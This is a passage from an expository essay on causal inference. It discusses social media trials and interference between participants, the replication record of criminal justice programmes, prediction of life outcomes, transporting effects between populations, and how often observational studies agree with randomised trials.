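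Polakow and colleagues think the idea of one-way causation no longer applies in financial markets, where prices affect beliefs and beliefs affect prices. They add that "A causes B" and "B causes A" cannot be told apart unless someone intervenes. Intervening in a stock market is hard, but researchers can toss a coin to decide whether Maria runs this week, so her mood no longer determines whether she does.

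### Social media and teenage mental health

Randomising individuals doesn't help when the important reactions are other people's. The debate about social media is the best current example. Since about 2012, American teenagers have reported more depression and distress, and their rates of self-harm and suicide have risen. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame much of this on smartphones and social media. Felton (2026) calls this the social media hypothesis in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*.

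Critics reply that people who give up social media hardly feel any better. In two large experiments before the 2020 American election, Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. According to the magazine Reason (2025), 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users took part. A combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Petrova (2026), in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, reports on a review that combined many studies and found that giving up the platforms entirely made people feel neither better nor worse. The critics argue that these effects would be much larger if social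 media were the main reason for the decline, so something else must explain most of it.

Felton doesn't dispute the results but argues that they answer a different question. People in the trials quit after years of use, usually for a few weeks, while the hypothesis is about teenagers who join young and stay for years. A girl who has learned to compare herself with everyone she sees online may keep doing so long after she deletes the app. Most importantly, a person who quits for a trial does so while nearly everyone they know keeps using the app.

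Suppose that at one school a pupil's depression score is 10, plus 2 if she uses social media, plus 4 times the share of her schoolmates who use it. Let Y(a, b) be her score, where a is 1 if she quits and 0 if she doesn't, and b is 1 if all her schoolmates quit and 0 if none do. At the start everybody uses it, so her score is Y(0, 0) = 16.

- If she alone quits: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 14 − 16 = −2.
- If everybody quits: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 10 − 16 = −6.

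Felton calls these the local and global effects. A trial that picked one pupil from each of ten thousand such schools would estimate the local effect very accurately but would not measure the other four points. The participants would all be at different schools, so the interference would come only from pupils outside the trial.

He describes several routes by which other people's use could affect someone who has quit:

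- Her friends may show her posts on their own phones.
- If social media makes them anxious or low, their mood may spread to her.
- They may do most of their socialising online, which leaves her out and gives her fewer chances to meet them in person.
- Institutions may adapt. If bad news spreads faster online, newspapers may print more of it, and she may read the newspapers. This route can also do good, for instance if public pressure makes companies remove harmful content.

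Being left out could reverse the result. At another imaginary school, where higher scores are worse, a pupil scores 15 when everyone uses social media, 16 if she alone quits, and 10 if everyone quits. A trial there would correctly find that quitting makes a pupil worse off, although all the pupils would be much better off if they quit together.

Some evidence suggests that people see themselves in this position. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) concludes from this kind of research that many people use social media because other people do. These amounts don't measure the students' mental health, though, and the students could be wrong about how much happier they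 would be.

Felton's argument shows only that small effects in these trials are compatible with large harm from mass adoption, and they are also compatible with no harm. The 4 in the first example is made up, and if the true figure were 0, the critics would be right. Felton himself doesn't endorse the whole hypothesis, and he accepts that economic troubles have plausibly harmed teenagers too. To measure the effect of other people's use, researchers need to change what whole groups do.

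### Trials of whole groups

A trial that randomises groups can detect effects that one randomising individuals misses. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a Facebook test of a change that affected how viewers replied to "stories", which are short-lived posts. When the company randomised individual users, it found no effect on the people who posted stories, because each of them had some viewers with the change and some without. When it randomised whole clusters of connected users, the number of people posting each day fell by 0.25%, and the number who got any feedback fell by 1.2%.

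For social media and mental health, the ideal would be to recruit whole schools of children who have never used it and encourage the pupils at half of them, chosen at random, to stay off it for years. This would be expensive, partly because pupils at the same school resemble each other. If each school has m pupils and the correlation between schoolmates' scores is ρ, the trial needs about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

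times as many pupils as one that randomises individuals. With 200 pupils in each school and a correlation of only 0.02, that is five times as many. Some children would join anyway, and many would have friends at other schools.

The closest study so far is a trial in Indonesia, which Felton considers suggestive. *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026), by the polling firm SMRC, reports that SMRC and Princeton University randomly assigned 1,502 adults to quit social media for a month on their own, to quit with willing members of their household, or to join a comparison group. Relative to the comparison group, well-being rose by 0.8 points out of 100 among those who quit alone and by 1.6 among those who quit with their households. Only the second gain was statistically significant.

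This is weaker evidence for group effects than it looks. The household group was nearly twice as large as the group who quit alone, so a gain of the same size was more likely to reach significance there. SMRC doesn't report a test of the difference between the two groups. Relatives who agreed to quit also received money, which may have made the household happier. On the other hand, Felton notes that only about a third of the other household members complied, so the trial may have understated the effect of quitting together. In any case, a teenager's classmates probably matter more to her online life than an adult's relatives do to his.

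School phone bans also affect whole groups, and the results so far give the critics some support. Saffer (2026), in *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, found no sign that bans in American states had improved students' mental health, though he calls the results preliminary. National Elf Service's *Smartphone bans in schools are not associated with better mental wellbeing* summarises a comparison of 1,127 pupils at 30 schools, which found no difference in well-being between strict and permissive schools. But these policies may barely have changed what pupils do. ProMarket's *School smartphone bans show no effect on youth mental health* (2026) reports no evidence that bans reduce the total time pupils spend on their phones each week. These results are a good reason to expect little from school bans, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if teenagers didn't use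 social media.

A British study points the other way. Veramendi (2026), in *Smartphones and children's mental health*, looked at a pact in which parents promise not to give their children a smartphone before the age of 14. He compared changes in pupils' mental-health needs between English schools where many parents had signed and similar schools, and found benefits that were larger in neighbourhoods with more signatures. We would expect this pattern whether or not other children's phones did harm, because where more parents sign, more children go without a phone, and the average would improve even if a phone harmed only the child who had it. A researcher could test for harm from other children's phones by checking whether children whose parents didn't sign did better where most other parents had. Parents also weren't assigned to the pact at random, so schools with many signatures may have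 been changing in other ways.

Laws that apply to a whole country could reveal more, including how institutions adapt. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (November 2026) announced a study that will use two decades of data to examine such restrictions. But in a single country, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the law, and anything else that changes at the same time could confound that estimate. Even a good estimate of a law's effect wouldn't fully explain the past decline, because removing social media now may not undo whatever effects its arrival had.

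### Reactions are causes too

Defenders of causal inference can reasonably reply to most of these objections that a reaction is one more effect to study. Publishing a forecast changes who goes to the gym, an article about happiness changes how someone feels about a film, and a class that gives up social media changes the evenings of the one girl who had already quit. Researchers can vary whether each of these things happens and compare the results. Reflexivity even depends on causation, since publishing a forecast can make it false only by changing what people do.

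The reply works best when researchers can see the same reaction many times. The gym manager could observe it every Monday, but a government that reforms pensions once in a generation has few such chances. Reactions can also change as people learn. Suppose members notice that the gym's forecasts have become reliable and take them more seriously, so that f(p) becomes 0.8 − 0.8p. If the manager still announces 0.533, only 37% of the places will fill. He can work out a new forecast, about 0.444, but only after finding out that their reaction has changed.

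Lucas's solution was to model what people want and the limits on what they can do, in the hope that these stay the same when policies change. This is another reason to base well-being policy on theory, as Fabian and colleagues want. Lucas's approach works for the yearly bonus, because people want money as much as before and a researcher can add a variable for their changed expectations. It works less well for Hacking's patients, whose understanding of themselves changed along with the diagnosis, because nobody in 1950 could have added a variable for a way of being ill that didn't yet exist.

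Reflexivity threatens invariance, because a relation may stop holding once people know about it. It doesn't make earlier findings false. If running made people in Maria's town happier before the newspaper article, that remains true whatever happened afterwards. How far the result will hold in future depends on why running helps. Any benefit from better sleep probably doesn't depend on how many people have read the article, but a benefit from having the park to oneself would disappear quite quickly.

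Most findings about happiness reach so few people, and change their behaviour so little, that publishing them can hardly affect whether they remain true. Reflexivity is a much bigger problem for advice that millions of people follow, and for technologies such as social media, where a person's experience depends on how many others have joined.

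## Whether effects last and travel

A result can fail to hold elsewhere even if nobody has heard of it. The sceptics' best claim is that the causes of behaviour and happiness are local. If what happens to people has many small causes, and the effect of each depends on the others, a trial can measure an effect correctly and its result can still be a poor guide to the effect next year or in the next town. Researchers can check how often this happens by repeating trials and following people for longer.

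### Fifty years of trials in criminal justice

Criminal justice has an unusually long record of randomized trials. Megan Stevenson, an economist who teaches law at the University of Virginia, argues in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023) that most of the reforms tested had little lasting effect, and that those that worked usually failed when tried elsewhere.

Her broadest evidence is a 2006 survey by criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh, who looked for every trial of the previous fifty years that had at least 100 participants, measured offending and was written up in English. They found 122 trials of programmes such as therapy, job training, boot camps, intensive probation and prison visits meant to scare teenagers. In 77 trials (63%) the estimated effect was in the desired direction, and in 29 (24%) the benefit was statistically significant. These figures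 include short-lived effects, and Stevenson gives no total for lasting ones.

Most of the 29 successes never had a second trial. Stevenson describes what happened to several well-known programmes that did, including some more recent than the survey.

| Programme | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting suspects after domestic violence calls | Far fewer repeat incidents over six months | Significant benefit in one of six trials |
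| Therapy for young offenders and their families | Large falls in reoffending in four trials, all run by the therapy's inventor | Average effect near zero across 15 trials, after correcting for unpublished results |
| Project HOPE: immediate but short jail stays for breaking probation rules | Large falls in drug use and time in jail | No detectable improvement at five sites |
| Counselling that taught Chicago teenagers to think before reacting | 45–50% fewer arrests for violent crime | Effects close to zero in later groups |
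| Summer jobs for teenagers | 43% less violence in Chicago over 16 months | Less involvement with the justice system in several cities, though the crimes affected varied |

Governments sometimes acted before the later results came in. The first domestic violence trial helped justify mandatory arrest laws across the United States, and at least 160 places adopted programmes like Project HOPE within a few years.

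Stevenson compares a person's life to an orange in a large bowl. Someone can push the orange up the side, but it rolls back when they let go. She calls the forces that pull people back "stabilisers". A training scheme may get a former prisoner a temporary job, but whatever made it hard for him to find work is still there when the scheme ends. Reformers hope for what she calls a cascade, in which the job leads to a home and the home to a more settled life. Her evidence suggests that cascades are rare. She admits that these terms only restate the pattern more abstractly. She offers more of an explanation in a Social Science Space interview, *Megan Stevenson on Why Interventions in the Criminal Justice System Don't Work* (2024). She says people are already building the best lives they can within their constraints, which a short programme seldom removes.

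Her claim is about small-scale interventions that researchers can randomise, which excludes things like social class. It is mainly about their indirect or long-term effects, since no trial is needed to show that food fills hungry people. She thinks the pattern extends to education and other social policy but not to medicine, and she says she isn't claiming that "nothing works ever".

### How much the failures prove

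*The Hubris of Social Scientists*, one of about a dozen responses published by the online magazine Vital City, accepts the pattern but denies that it reveals anything special about society, because most new ideas fail in every field. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate before human trials go on sale. Social problems are also much older than most drugs. The Romans knew that street lighting might reduce crime, so it would be surprising if reformers had overlooked a cheap and powerful remedy for centuries.

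Another common reply is that the trials were too small. Wheeler (2024), in *Some things work*, says a realistic programme might cut reoffending by 10% or crime by 20%, and that detecting such effects typically takes more than 1,000 people. Suppose half of a comparison group reoffends and a programme reduces that to 40%. A trial with 100 people would find a statistically significant benefit only about one time in six, compared with about nine times in ten for a trial with 1,000.

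Weak trials can't explain the whole record, though. If all 122 programmes had worked that well and each trial had about 150 people, roughly a quarter of the results would have been significant, much as Farrington and Welsh found. But nearly nine in ten estimates would then have been in the right direction, and only 63% were. If no programme had worked, chance would have produced only about three significant benefits instead of 29. Researchers may have left some failures unpublished, but the most likely explanation is that some programmes helped, many did little and a few did harm.

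Nancy La Vigne, then director of the US government's National Institute of Justice, blames poor delivery. In Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation*, she imagines a trial of a scheme that lets prisoners go out to work. If lockdowns keep them from their jobs, the trial will show no benefit even if the idea is sound. Poor delivery must explain some failures, but Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* points out that admired programmes have also failed when people delivered them with great care. In any case, a programme that works only with unusually good staff and conditions is unlikely to work as well elsewhere, which is part of Stevenson's claim.

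Some critics think Stevenson overlooks successes. In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, the criminologist Aaron Chalfin lists hot spots policing (sending police to places with a lot of crime), better street lighting, planting vacant lots, summer jobs and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change habits of thought. Stevenson had discussed several of these and called the effect of hot spots policing small. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* says she relies too heavily on the 2006 survey and cites dozens of newer trials with positive results, but lists of successes can't show how common success is.

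Better evidence on that comes from Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials. It counted 13 large trials in which the US government tested an entire federal programme. Eleven had disappointing results, one found modest benefits and one found sizable ones. It also reports that Per Scholas, a job-training programme, raised earnings substantially in one trial and again when researchers repeated it. *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism* (2024) found a lasting benefit from randomly offering some young people facing fairly serious charges an alternative to ordinary prosecution. The offer reduced the chance of rearrest within six months by 19 percentage points, or 44%, and the reduction persisted four years later.

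Stevenson says the strongest criticism she has heard is that most programmes fail but a few work, replicate and expand, so researchers should keep looking for those few. The evidence fits that view well. It also gives little support to sceptics of causal inference, because it took randomised trials to find out that the programmes had failed, when observation and enthusiasm had suggested they worked. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* reviews projects in which police try to solve the problem behind a set of crimes. Scholarly studies in the review reported an average reduction of 18%, while projects entered for awards reported 79%.

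### When everything correlates

Without randomisation, complexity causes a different problem, because almost any two facts about a person are related. In the 1960s the American psychologists Paul Meehl and David Lykken examined questionnaires from about 57,000 high-school students in Minnesota. They tested all 105 possible pairs of 15 variables, such as sex, religion, number of siblings and whether the student liked school, and every pair showed a statistically significant relationship. Meehl later called these background correlations the "crud factor" and stressed that they were real, not flukes. They arise because families, schools and temperaments each affect so many things about a person.

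To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 in a sample of 100 people, but only 0.008 in a sample of 57,000. So a theory that predicts only that two things are correlated will almost always pass a significance test if the sample is large enough. A theory that also predicts whether the correlation is positive or negative will pass about half the time even if it is worthless.

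Meehl pointed out in 1967 that better measurement makes a theory in physics harder to confirm, because the theory often predicts a number, but a psychological theory that predicts only a direction becomes easier to confirm as samples grow. Rival theories can also predict the same direction. For instance, a positive correlation between exercise and happiness fits both the theory that exercise makes people happier and the theory that good health explains the whole correlation.

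Randomising avoids the problem because a coin toss doesn't depend on people's traits or circumstances. Causal graphs are more vulnerable, because a missing arrow often implies that some correlation is exactly zero, and a large enough survey will reject that even if the true figure is 0.01. Some of the failed tests that critics complain about may therefore come from graphs that are nearly right.

### Predicting how lives turn out

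If everything is related to everything else, a computer with enough data might predict people's lives well. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues tested this in a 2020 paper on the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used a study that had followed thousands of American children, many born to unmarried parents, from birth. For each of 4,242 families, researchers had 12,942 variables from the years up to the child's ninth birthday. They gave 160 teams these data, along with what had happened by age 15 in half of the families, and asked them to predict six outcomes for families whose results they hadn't seen.

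The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect accuracy. The best scores were about 0.2 for the children's school marks and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills. They were only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent losing a job, and a parent taking part in job training. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. The best machine-learning models predicted only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

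Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Their paper *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) separates two sources of error. First, an algorithm may not have enough families to learn from, in which case more data or a better algorithm would help. Second, the data leave out things that matter, including everything that happens after the last interview, so no algorithm can tell from a nine-year-old's records that a relative will die when she is 13.

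A known cause can be a poor predictor of individual outcomes. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 16% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. Smoking multiplies the risk by 16, yet it explains only about 7% of the variation in who gets the disease (an R² of 0.07), because most smokers never get it. Ending smoking would still prevent most of the cancers. Likewise, exercise could make a worthwhile difference to happiness while explaining very little of the variation between people.

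The challenge is evidence against claims to know most of what determines how a child's life turns out, and against basing serious decisions about a single family on such predictions. Its results are also compatible with unmeasured confounders, though not every missing cause is a confounder. A death in the family several years after nursery can affect a child's marks without having influenced which nursery she attended.

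### Averages and individuals

Benefits and harms can cancel out in an average, as they did in the imaginary family offered heart transplants. Suppose running raises life satisfaction by 2 points in half of a town and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0,

and a trial can miss both effects completely. If the people who benefit start at 5 and the people who suffer start at 7, then without running half the town scores 5 and half scores 7. With running, the first half rises to 7 and the second half falls to 5. The two groups in the trial would end up with the same average and the same spread of scores, as if running had done nothing. A researcher who had asked everyone for a score beforehand could solve the puzzle by comparing runners and non-runners who began at 5, then doing the same for those who began at 7.

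Researchers therefore often look for groups that respond differently. According to *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, supporters of "growth mindset" programmes, which teach students that ability can be developed, used to claim large benefits overall and now emphasise particular groups and circumstances. They may be right, but a researcher who tests enough groups will probably find one where a useless programme seems to work. A claim that a programme works only for struggling students is much more convincing if the researchers made it before seeing the data.

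Repeated measurement can help estimate a treatment's effect on one person. Maria could toss a coin every Sunday to decide whether to run that week, and record her mood on Saturday. Sparkes (2026), in *Causal Inference for Case Studies in Behavioral Health*, describes studies like this, which switch a treatment on and off and often randomise the order. If Maria's weekly mood normally has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, ten weeks with running and ten without would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 0.7 points. She would probably detect an effect of 2 points but not one of half a point.

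Such designs need the same assumptions as Holland's scientific solution, including that the treatment's effect wears off, but Sparkes points out that therapy is supposed to have lasting effects.

A well-measured personal effect may not be permanent. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, show that an effect can vary within the same person over time and between repeats of the same study. Even with perfect randomisation, the same trial can suggest that a treatment helps or harms, depending on which of these variations a researcher averages over. Maria would learn from her twenty weeks how running affected her that spring, so she might want to repeat the test in winter.

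### Lists of what works

Governments make decisions for thousands of people at once, and many consult official lists of programmes that have succeeded in trials. Cartwright thinks these lists are little help in judging whether a programme will work elsewhere. *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), which she wrote with Jeremy Hardie, explains that a programme is only one of the factors that produce its result, just as a struck match also needs oxygen to light. Officials need to find out which other factors the programme relied on and whether they are present locally.

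A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers advice and extra food for their children, and malnutrition fell. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. In many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so mothers couldn't act on the advice. The principle that better-informed carers feed children better may have been true in both places, but teaching mothers was the wrong way to apply it in Bangladesh.

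A single entry on a list can also cover programmes with very different effects. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* reviews schemes in which police and community workers warn likely offenders directly and offer them help. The average effect was 0.66 standard deviations for schemes aimed at gangs but 0.09 for those aimed at drug markets. *Letting Work What Works* examined Dutch programmes that an official institute had rated as promising. The programmes reduced juvenile delinquency by about 12% on average, but 57% of the variation in results was between studies, so an official couldn't assume a particular programme would achieve the average.

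*When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, written by the head of a laboratory that helps governments deliver services, adds that lists of approved programmes can prevent improvement. Once a programme has official approval, its providers are reluctant to change it, and governments may fund it ahead of a good local alternative. It also suggests giving a third group in each trial the cost of the programme in cash, since a programme can work and still be worse than handing over the money.

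A list is still useful as a set of candidates. Trials have also helped to end bad programmes. A review of trials found that prison visits meant to frighten teenagers increased delinquency, although the idea had sounded sensible.

### Carrying an effect to another place

Pearl and another computer scientist, Elias Bareinboim, worked out when a researcher can calculate an effect in one population from a trial in another. They call this transporting the effect. The researcher draws a causal graph and marks every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. Leaving out a mark, like leaving out an arrow, is the stronger assumption, because it means that the variable arises in the same way in both populations.

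In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic Z is, such as loneliness, and Z was settled before the treatment. Then

P*(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | do(X), Z = z) × P*(Z = z),

where the star marks the new population. The formula resembles the adjustment formula for confounding, but the weights come from somewhere else.

Suppose a trial in Maria's town finds that running raises life satisfaction by 1 point among lonely people, who make company through it, and by 0.2 among everyone else. Half the town is lonely, so the average effect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. In a second town only 10% are lonely, so the expected effect there is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Nobody had to run a trial in the second town, but the researcher did have to know three things:

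- how large the effect was among lonely people and among others in the trial;
- what share of people in the second town are lonely;
- that nothing else which alters the effect of running differs between the towns.

Surveys and trials can supply the numbers, but the last item is an assumption. If the second town has no running club, a lonely person there might gain nothing, and reweighting the original results would not reveal this. The method also fails if the trial included no lonely people, because the trial then provides no estimate of the effect on them.

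Whether to reweight also depends on why the towns differ. Suppose half the people in the second town are lonely too, but they dislike admitting it, so only 10% say so in a survey. The true effect there is still 0.6, but reweighting would wrongly give 0.28. This is a serious danger in happiness research, because people in different places may use the same words and scales differently. Pearl and Bareinboim's graphs can represent both situations and show whether to reweight in each, but the researcher has to know which one applies.

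This makes Cartwright's objection more precise without removing it. In her Bangladeshi example, the difference was who controls the food, which researchers could have asked about in advance. But some of Project HOPE's early success may have been due to its founding judge, and it is hard to know what to measure about him or how to find the same quality in other judges elsewhere.

### Effects that have held up

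Some findings fail to replicate elsewhere because they were never true. In 2018, Many Labs 2 repeated 28 published psychology experiments with about 15,000 people in dozens of countries. Roughly half of the findings replicated. Those that didn't mostly failed everywhere, and results generally varied less between places than they would if human behaviour depended entirely on local context. However, the experiments were short tasks with immediate results, which are easier to reproduce than a change in someone's life.

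In social policy, the most dependable effects also tend to be direct. All the American trials of a guaranteed income between the 1960s and the 1980s found that people who received the money worked somewhat less, but their health and spending habits changed little. Subsidised jobs raise employment while the subsidy lasts. Across dozens of tests, hot spots policing reduced crime slightly on average, but researchers know less about its long-term effects. *The Effectiveness of Germany’s Compulsory Forensic Addiction Treatment* describes an overview of 219 reviews of criminal justice programmes, which found that they reduced reoffending by about 12% on average. Effects were weaker when programmes dealt less directly with the behaviour and the conditions in which it occurs.

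These effects all involve few steps between cause and outcome, and a change that is still in place when researchers measure the result. They also don't depend much on a gifted judge or counsellor. Street lights keep working every night, while a course has to alter what people do after it ends. Vital City's *It's Hard to Change People* similarly argues that changing people's surroundings is easier than changing people.

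Childhood is a partial exception. Children whose families moved to less poor neighbourhoods before they were 13 later earned more and were more likely to go to college, though they weren't arrested less often. Some early trials of free preschool found benefits that lasted into adulthood, but larger programmes have had mixed results. The evidence on summer jobs, the best example of replication in Stevenson's review, is less certain than it looks there. A later review, *Impact of summer programmes on the outcomes of disadvantaged or ‘at risk’*, found no clear average effect of summer programmes on crime, though it covered only a few studies.

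Observational research on life satisfaction shows a similar pattern. The psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues followed thousands of Germans for many years. On average, people became more satisfied around the time they married, then drifted back towards their earlier level within a few years. People who lost their jobs recovered only partly, even after finding new ones. So some changes in happiness do last, but the size of the first reaction doesn't show which ones. A trial of running that stops measuring after twelve weeks can't show whether people will still be happier a year later, especially if most of them have stopped running by then.

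## How often correlations point to the right action

Researchers can check how often correlations reflect real effects by comparing the results of observational studies and randomised trials that tried to answer the same questions. The two kinds of study may agree on the direction of an effect, for instance that a treatment helps, but disagree on its size. Knowing the direction is often enough for someone considering an easy, safe habit, but someone considering an operation or a new career also needs to know the size.

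### Drugs

Medicine has the most comparisons of this kind. Cochrane's *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials* combined 34 earlier reviews and found that observational studies and randomised trials differed by about 8% on average. This average can hide larger errors in individual studies, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one observational study overstates a drug's effect and another understates it by the same proportion, their average error is zero even though both are wrong.

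*Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared randomised trials with non-randomised studies on 346 questions about drugs. It used odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome with the drug by the odds without it. For 35% of the questions, the odds ratio from one kind of study was at least twice that from the other. One kind of study clearly showed a benefit and the other clearly showed harm for only four questions. For 20% of the questions, the non-randomised studies showed a benefit while the trials were inconclusive.

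Direction looks much less reliable in *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (Hong, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), where the two estimates pointed in opposite directions in 40.5% of 74 comparisons. But that figure includes every estimate, however uncertain, and many of the comparisons were between two similar treatments. If two drugs work almost equally well, chance can easily make either look better, and a patient who picks the slightly worse one loses little. In 17.6% of the comparisons, the estimates pointed in opposite directions and also differed by more than chance would easily explain.

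Wang and Schneeweiss's team re-created 32 drug trials from American insurance records (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). To give the observational data the best possible chance of matching the trials, they chose trials whose patients, drugs and outcomes they could identify in the records, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. The correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82. About two-thirds of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval.

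In their published figures, 30 of the trials have a single database estimate to compare with, and two of those trials found no difference at all. The database estimate pointed in the same direction as the trial in 22 of the other 28, and in 13 of the 16 trials that found a statistically significant benefit.

Matching improved the estimates of an effect's size but not of its direction. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had 13% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The raw database comparison suggested 43% fewer, and matching brought this down to 18%. Across the project, matching reduced the typical gap between database and trial from about 31% to 13%. But the raw comparisons had also agreed with the trials on direction in 22 of 28 cases. These comparisons were already better than most raw correlations, because the researchers had included only patients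 who roughly met the trial's entry rules.

The worst disagreement was about a treatment for chronic lung disease. The trial found that it reduced flare-ups by 15%, while the database analysis suggested that it increased them by 13%. But patients in the trial had to stop their usual medication when it began, which may itself have caused flare-ups in the comparison group. Patients in the database hadn't stopped in the same way, so the two studies partly measured different effects. Wang and Schneeweiss judged that they had copied the trial's design closely in half of the 32 cases. The correlation with the trial results was 0.93 in that half and 0.53 in the other.

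Later evidence is a little less favourable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 where the observational design closely matched the trial's, and 59% of the observational estimates were within 20% of the trial's. Researchers who already know a trial's result may favour analyses that reproduce it, even unintentionally. The insurance project guarded against this by registering its plans in advance. It also predicted the results of two unfinished trials, and both predictions agreed with the eventual results.

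### Advertisements and arithmetic

Observational studies have done much worse at measuring the effects of advertising. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Facebook experiments. Each one randomised who could see an advertisement, so the researchers knew its true average effect. They then ignored the randomised comparison group and tried to estimate the same effect by comparing people who had seen the advertisement with people who could have seen it but hadn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 facts about each user, by matching similar users and by a newer machine-learning method.

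The table shows the median "lift", which is the percentage by which the advertisement increased each action.

| Action | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The typical estimate correctly showed that advertisements increase sales, but this was easy to get right because advertisements seldom put people off. The medians also don't show how often the direction was right for individual campaigns. The errors in size would have led to bad decisions. A company that needed a 10% increase in purchases to cover its costs would lose money on the typical campaign, but would continue it if it relied on either method.

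The estimates were too high because Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond. It chooses who sees each one in an automatic auction whenever there is a space to fill, and it doesn't keep all the information it used. So even 5,000 facts about a user left out some of what determined who saw the advertisement. A study of exercise has the same problem if people go running when they wake up feeling good and nobody records how they felt.

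Childhood skills are closer to what happiness researchers study. Children who are good at maths before they start school tend to be good at it years later, which suggests that early teaching could have lasting benefits. *Risky Business* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a randomised trial of a new preschool maths curriculum in 42 American schools. In the schools that didn't use the curriculum, a child who was one standard deviation ahead at the end of preschool was still more than 0.4 standard deviations ahead in fifth grade (about age 11), after adjustment for background and earlier scores.

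The curriculum raised preschool scores by 0.63 standard deviations. If the correlation had reflected cause and effect, the children should still have been about 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.25 standard deviations ahead in fifth grade. They were about 0.09 ahead, which chance could explain. The correlation predicted the benefit after one year quite accurately, but almost none of the benefit was left by fourth grade. Another analysis of the same trial found a statistically significant benefit in fifth grade, so the correlation may have predicted the right direction even at that age.

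The observational data had contained a warning sign, because early maths scores in a national American survey predicted later reading about as well as they predicted later maths. Learning to count probably doesn't help children read that much. More likely, general ability and family circumstances affect both subjects, and the adjustments hadn't captured them. This kind of check doesn't need a trial. Someone who thinks exercise makes people happier could check whether adult exercise predicts something it can't plausibly affect, such as childhood happiness.

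### Why drug studies agree better

A study that compares two drugs for the same illness starts with fairly similar people, because everyone in it is ill, has seen a doctor and has agreed to take something. The doctor's choice between the drugs often depends on things in the records, such as age and other illnesses. The treatment is also well defined and starts on a known date. Studies of exercise have few of these advantages. People who run differ from people who don't in many ways, they start gradually, and they start partly because of how they feel.

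Even drug studies have trouble when they lose these advantages. In three of the diabetes trials, the comparison group took a placebo, which nobody prescribes in ordinary practice. Wang and Schneeweiss had to use patients on much cheaper drugs as the comparison group instead, and expected differences in wealth to distort the results. One of the three trials found no difference between the groups, while the database showed a 19% benefit.

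Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural, lifestyle, financial and educational treatments from their review because these are hard to standardise and measure, so we can't use their figures to judge how far to trust a correlation between running and happiness. In their 2024 review of causal inference, Bailey and colleagues doubt that observational studies of behaviour often have only a few major confounders, so adjusting for the obvious ones may not be enough.

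The online essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* goes further, arguing that even the best correlational research can barely predict the results of randomised experiments better than a coin toss. One of its examples is a 1987 study of two American job programmes. For one programme, none of 12 observational estimates came reasonably close to the experimental result, and for the other, four of 12 did.

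The essay's explanation is that as the number of variables grows, the number of correlations probably grows much faster than the number of direct effects. Suppose health affects ten aspects of a person's life, none of which affects the others. Those ten effects also produce 45 correlations between pairs of the ten aspects. Only 10 of the resulting 55 correlated pairs, fewer than one in five, are causal.

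However, researchers usually study a drug because laboratory work suggests it should do something, rather than picking pairs at random. The drug studies were clearly better than chance at finding the direction of an effect. The studies of job programmes tested whether estimates were close in size, which is harder. The essay may be nearer the truth for behaviour, but nobody has yet studied habits the way the insurance project studied drugs.

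### Income and happiness

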